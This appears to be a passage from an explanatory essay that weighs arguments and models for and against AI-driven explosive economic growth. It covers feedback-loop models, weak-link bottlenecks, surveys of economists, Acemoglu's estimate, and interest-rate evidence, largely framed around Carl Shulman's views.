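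*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Korinek and colleagues, 2026) models several kinds of research that speed one another up. Feedback loops that are too weak to sustain acceleration alone can sustain it together. Suppose that a 1% improvement in software raises the pace of software progress by 0.6% and the pace of chip progress by 0.5%, and that a 1% improvement in chips raises the pace of chip progress by 0.6% and the pace of software progress by 0.5%. Neither technology could sustain acceleration alone, because 0.6 is less than one. But when both improve by 1%, the pace of each rises by 1.1%, which is enough. Higher output strengthens the loops further by paying for more research.

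In their simulation, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of other sectors leads to a singularity, or infinite growth, within six years, although Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects literally infinite growth. The simulation starts with software research fully automated, which had not happened when Cunningham and colleagues measured a weaker loop in 2026, so the two results are compatible.

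These studies are not fully independent of one another. Davidson wrote or co-wrote four of them, Halperin also worked on the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, and Erdil and Besiroglu received funding from Open Philanthropy and thanked Shulman for his comments. The models also share an important condition, that AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if this condition holds.

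## Why do most economists expect much slower growth?

Most economists who consider very capable AI expect it to raise growth by about one percentage point. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, 52 people working at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median economist expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year both up to 2030 and in the late 2040s.

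The researchers also asked what would happen if AI advanced rapidly by 2030. In this scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, at no greater cost, and robots can help in any home or factory. The economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average. The table shows each group's median forecast for yearly US growth in 2045–2049.

| Group | Overall forecast | Forecast if AI advances rapidly |
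|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Even the AI experts' forecast is far below 30%. In the rapid scenario, the median economist gave growth only a 10% chance of exceeding 7%, and the median AI expert gave it only a 10% chance of exceeding 9.3%.

The economists most often cited slow adoption, pointing out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to affect productivity. Some also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. These doubts were compatible with the scenario because it described what AI could do, not how widely people used it.

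The researchers invited almost 4,900 experts, so those who answered may not be typical, although reweighting the economists by experience and region changed the results little. According to Karger and colleagues, most of the leading economists in a 2025 Clark Center poll also expected AI to raise productivity but were unsure by how much.

### Weak links

The Stanford economist Charles Jones calls the bottlenecks in production "weak links." In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he argues that growth will speed up only once machines have taken over the vast majority of them.

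Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give a more general version of the formula in the earlier worked example, which assumed an elasticity of 0.5. If machines do some tasks in unlimited amounts and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by:

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here s is those tasks' current share of GDP, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The table applies the formula to software, about 2% of GDP, and to the half of all human work that they treat as cognitive, about a third of GDP.

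| Elasticity | Gain from unlimited software | Gain from unlimited cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

Jones and Tonetti prefer an elasticity of 0.3, at which unlimited cognitive work raises GDP by less than a fifth. But the calculation assumes the displaced workers stay idle, and output would rise further if they moved to the remaining tasks.

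Their full model lets automation spread over time. Better machines help to produce new ideas, which lead to better machines. They simulate two futures:

- If automation continues as it has in US business since 1950, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075.
- If all machines improve as fast as computers have, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

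In slides from May 2026, Jones raised the 2040 figure in the faster case to 13%. He summed up the results as "Growth could indeed explode — but slowly!" Even the slower case eventually reaches growth of 19% a year, though only after a very long time, so his disagreement with Shulman is largely about speed.

The historical estimates behind the model are uncertain. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to judge which tasks machines had taken over in each period. From those judgments, they estimate that machines in private business have improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the same tasks. If automation was only half as fast as ChatGPT judged, the gap could be as small as 0.1 percentage points a year.

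They also find that at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity since 1950 would not have happened if businesses had stopped automating new tasks that year. So partial automation may have produced most of the ordinary growth without speeding it up.

Coey objects that new ideas in this model improve machines across all tasks at once, whereas companies have strong reasons to focus research on whatever is holding them back. He also suggests adding digital workers to the model, whose numbers would grow with investment. This would weaken the model's main limit on growth, the slow improvement of human labour.

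The blogger Bayesian Investor argues in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) that the elasticity stops mattering once people are no longer the weak links. The post forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because the blogger expects robots to match people at general physical work by about 2030. Bayesian Investor reads Jones and Tonetti's slower case as implying a date in the 2040s or later.

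A model with weak links can still produce fast growth if automation is quick enough. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by the research institute of the AI company Anthropic, describes three possible paths to 2030 without assigning them probabilities. In the most extreme, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and growth reaches 15% a year, even though the model leaves out advances in robotics. Faster research contributes very little to that growth because physical tasks still slow research down. In the mildest, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth.

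### Shulman's reply to the Baumol effect

Weak links produce the Baumol effect. As some industries become more productive, their prices fall, and industries that improve slowly take a growing share of spending. Farming once dominated the economy, but it is now such a small part that even a huge improvement would add little to GDP.

Shulman told 80,000 Hours that this cannot prevent an enormous expansion. Suppose AI can improve everything except an industry that makes up 1% of the economy. He argued that everything else will have grown a thousandfold or more, and overall consumption at least a hundredfold, by the time that industry accounts for 99% of spending.

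The weak-link formula gives exactly a hundredfold increase if the elasticity is 0.5. At Jones and Tonetti's value of 0.3, output rises only about sevenfold, but it would rise about 700-fold if all the displaced workers could move into the last 1% of tasks. Over twenty years, a sevenfold increase means growth of about 10% a year, while a 700-fold increase means about 39%. Shulman's conclusion therefore depends on how easily tasks can replace one another and workers can move between them.

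He also pointed out that the world became hundreds of times richer after the Industrial Revolution, despite the Baumol effect in farming. This is good evidence that the effect does not limit the eventual size of an economy. It is weaker evidence about how fast an economy can grow, since even a 300-fold increase over 250 years is growth of only about 2.3% a year.

### Bottlenecks that are not human jobs

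Many of the bottlenecks that economists suggested to Shulman were jobs. They said that even with unlimited research, companies would still need managers, marketers and entrepreneurs. He replied that people learn to do these jobs, so in his view the objection contradicts the premise that AI can learn every human job. Similarly, he said that robots may arrive later than software, but he saw no reason why they could never do the manual work that humans do.

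Other limits would remain even if machines could do every job. The economist Timothy Taylor notes in *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) that AI will not create more land or natural resources. Shulman accepts that such limits would eventually end fast growth. As an extreme case, he imagined people who cared only about time with the original *Mona Lisa*. AI could not make them richer, but he thought real people would also want more energy, machinery and housing.

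The economy could grow for a long time before running short of energy. By Shulman's figures, capturing 5% or 10% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth would supply about a million watts per person, roughly a thousand times what people use now. If energy use grew as fast as output, an economy growing by 30% a year would reach that level in about 26 years.

Some processes also take a fixed amount of time. Shulman's examples included growing a crystal and cooling metal. He took this objection more seriously than most, because biology limits human population growth to about 4% a year however rich people become. But he had not found a process that would stop fast industrial growth. He expected AI to run many experiments at once, plan them better and replace some with simulations.

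The economist Matt Clancy was less confident in a 2023 debate with Tamay Besiroglu in *Asterisk* magazine. He argued that inventors must test things in the real world, and that a few slow steps can limit the speed of the whole process. He added that automation had already transformed much of the economy without accelerating growth. Besiroglu replied that no earlier technology could replace workers in general, so past automation was a poor guide. Shulman gives the same answer, but it leaves open how long the slowest experiments would take.

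Regulation could slow growth even if the technology worked. Shulman acknowledged that building restrictions have raised housing prices in New York and San Francisco to several times the cost of construction. He expected governments to relax such rules when the rewards became large enough, and pointed to how quickly China and Dubai build. If the law required a human to make certain decisions, he thought people would often just approve whatever their AI advisers recommended. His argument is weaker if the major powers agree to restrict AI instead of competing.

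Finally, people may prefer to have some things done by other people. The economists Karger and colleagues surveyed expected care and service jobs to make up 57% of the US labour force by 2050 if AI advances rapidly, up from 46% in 2025. Shulman doubted that this preference would last once machines became much better. A robot nanny could be available day and night, know the child well and have the skills of the best human carers. Parents with average incomes would have to work about an hour to pay for each hour of a human nanny's time, and he thought few would accept that. But his argument is weaker for friendship, sport or live performance, where part of the value comes from a person being involved.

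Shulman recommended Erdil and Besiroglu's 2023 review to Wiblin on these objections. Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine arguments against explosive growth, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the difficulty of making AI do what people want, and judged most of them unlikely to be decisive. They still thought high confidence in explosive growth was unwarranted. They were mainly uncertain about how strictly governments would regulate AI, how severe the physical bottlenecks would be, how quickly automation would happen and how valuable superhuman abilities would be.

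### Acemoglu's ten-year estimate

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, asked the narrower question of how much AI like that of the early 2020s would raise productivity within ten years. To estimate this, he multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI would affect by the average cost saving on those tasks.

He started with estimates that AI could help with about 20% of tasks, and that using it would be profitable for about 23% of those within the decade. That leaves 4.6% of all tasks. Two experiments with early AI tools suggested average savings of 27% in labour costs. Since labour is only a little over half of total costs, the overall saving is about 15%:

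4.6% × 15.4% ≈ 0.71%

Acemoglu's estimate is for the total gain over ten years, which works out to about 0.07% a year. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* contrasts it with scenarios from Anton Korinek in which GDP grows by as much as 18% a year. The two economists were studying very different technologies. Acemoglu's formula works for small changes, and it leaves out AI that does research or builds more machines.

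The estimate is also sensitive to its inputs. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same approach with different evidence and got a gain of about 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times Acemoglu's. Filippucci and colleagues at the OECD estimated 0.25 to 0.6 points. If AI can profitably do many more tasks than it could in 2024, the 4.6% figure is too low. Even the higher estimates would leave growth close to its historical range.

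### Nordhaus's tests

In a 2021 paper, Nordhaus looked for signs of an approaching singularity besides capital's share of income. He reasoned that if computers were becoming good substitutes for other inputs, productivity should grow faster, the economy should accumulate capital more quickly, and computers should take a rising share of spending. Most of the signs were missing, so he concluded that a singularity was not near.

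Later data have not clearly changed that result. Jones shows that information technology's share of the US economy has stayed at roughly 3% to 4.5% since 1985, because falling prices offset the growth in computing. Trammell's updated measures of capital's share of income were also flat.

However, in the figures that Jones and Tonetti use for private business, capital's share rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023. Most of that rise came before modern AI was in wide use, so AI can't be the main cause. If the share kept rising at the same pace, it would take about 150 years to reach 100%.

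Trammell warned that such measures can lag. Korinek and colleagues make a similar point about the labour market, where AI's effects have so far been small. The effects would be small at this stage whether AI's impact will stay modest or a much larger change is just beginning.

### Interest rates and share prices

In 2023, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish set out in detail the interest-rate argument that Patel put to Shulman. They concluded that financial markets were not expecting either explosive growth or a catastrophe soon. A standard formula for the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, is:

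r = ρ + θg + δ

Here ρ measures impatience, g is expected growth in consumption, θ measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption, and δ is the yearly risk of death from a catastrophe. If ρ is 1%, θ is 1 and δ is 0, the interest rate should be 3% when people expect growth of 2%, and 31% when they expect growth of 30%.

If investors were sure that growth would be 2% for fifteen years and then 30% for the next fifteen, a thirty-year bond should pay about 17% a year. If they saw a 10% chance of that outcome and a 90% chance of ordinary growth, the same formula gives only about 3.3%, because the bond keeps most of its value if growth stays ordinary. At even odds it gives about 5.3%. Low interest rates are therefore strong evidence that investors are not confident of explosive growth, but investors could still be giving it a modest chance.

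Thirty-year inflation-protected US government bonds paid about 1.5% in January 2023 and about 2.5% in late 2025. Heavier government borrowing could explain a rise of that size, and the rate was still far below what it would be if investors were confident of explosive growth.

The rise in Nvidia's share price fits Shulman's prediction that AI valuations would rise before interest rates did. The company's market value first closed above $1 trillion in June 2023, the month of the interview, and passed $5 trillion in October 2025. But investors would also pay more for Nvidia if they expected AI to be very profitable while the economy grew at its usual rate.

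Investors may also have trouble acting on a belief in explosive growth. Someone who expects to be rich in 2040 can borrow only what lenders will allow today, and nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will die out. These limits weaken the argument from interest rates, though large investors could still profit by betting that long-term bonds will fall in price.

### Is Shulman fair to economists?

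Shulman thought many economists rejected the idea of explosive growth out of habit. Economists had taught for generations that new machines destroy some jobs but create others, and had seen repeated predictions of mass unemployment fail. In his view, this made them quick to dismiss the idea of AI that could do every job. He said several capable economists had at first ruled out explosive growth because they assumed, without saying so, that AI would fail at many human tasks. Some changed their minds when they considered AI that could do all of those tasks, while others told him such AI was too far from current technology to be interesting.

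That does not describe the economists who have since studied the question closely very well. Jones and Tonetti model complete automation and find that it leads to explosive growth. Participants in Karger and colleagues' survey spent an average of eight hours on it and read a detailed description of highly capable AI. The researchers found that participants disagreed about long-run growth mostly because they had different views of what such AI would do to the economy, rather than of how soon it would arrive.

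Yet the survey also partly supports Shulman. If AI advances rapidly, the median economist expects 55% of American adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, compared with about 62% now. That is hard to reconcile with machines doing nearly all paid work at competitive cost. The economists must expect either that AI will remain unable to do many tasks, or that companies will still be slow to adopt it twenty years after it surpasses people at most tasks.

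Wiblin suggested to Shulman that adoption is slow partly because human managers have to work out how to use each new technology. Once AI can manage a company better than people, it could also plan its own adoption. Shulman agreed that this was very important. The economists' examples of slow adoption, such as electricity and personal computers, are all technologies that depended on human managers.
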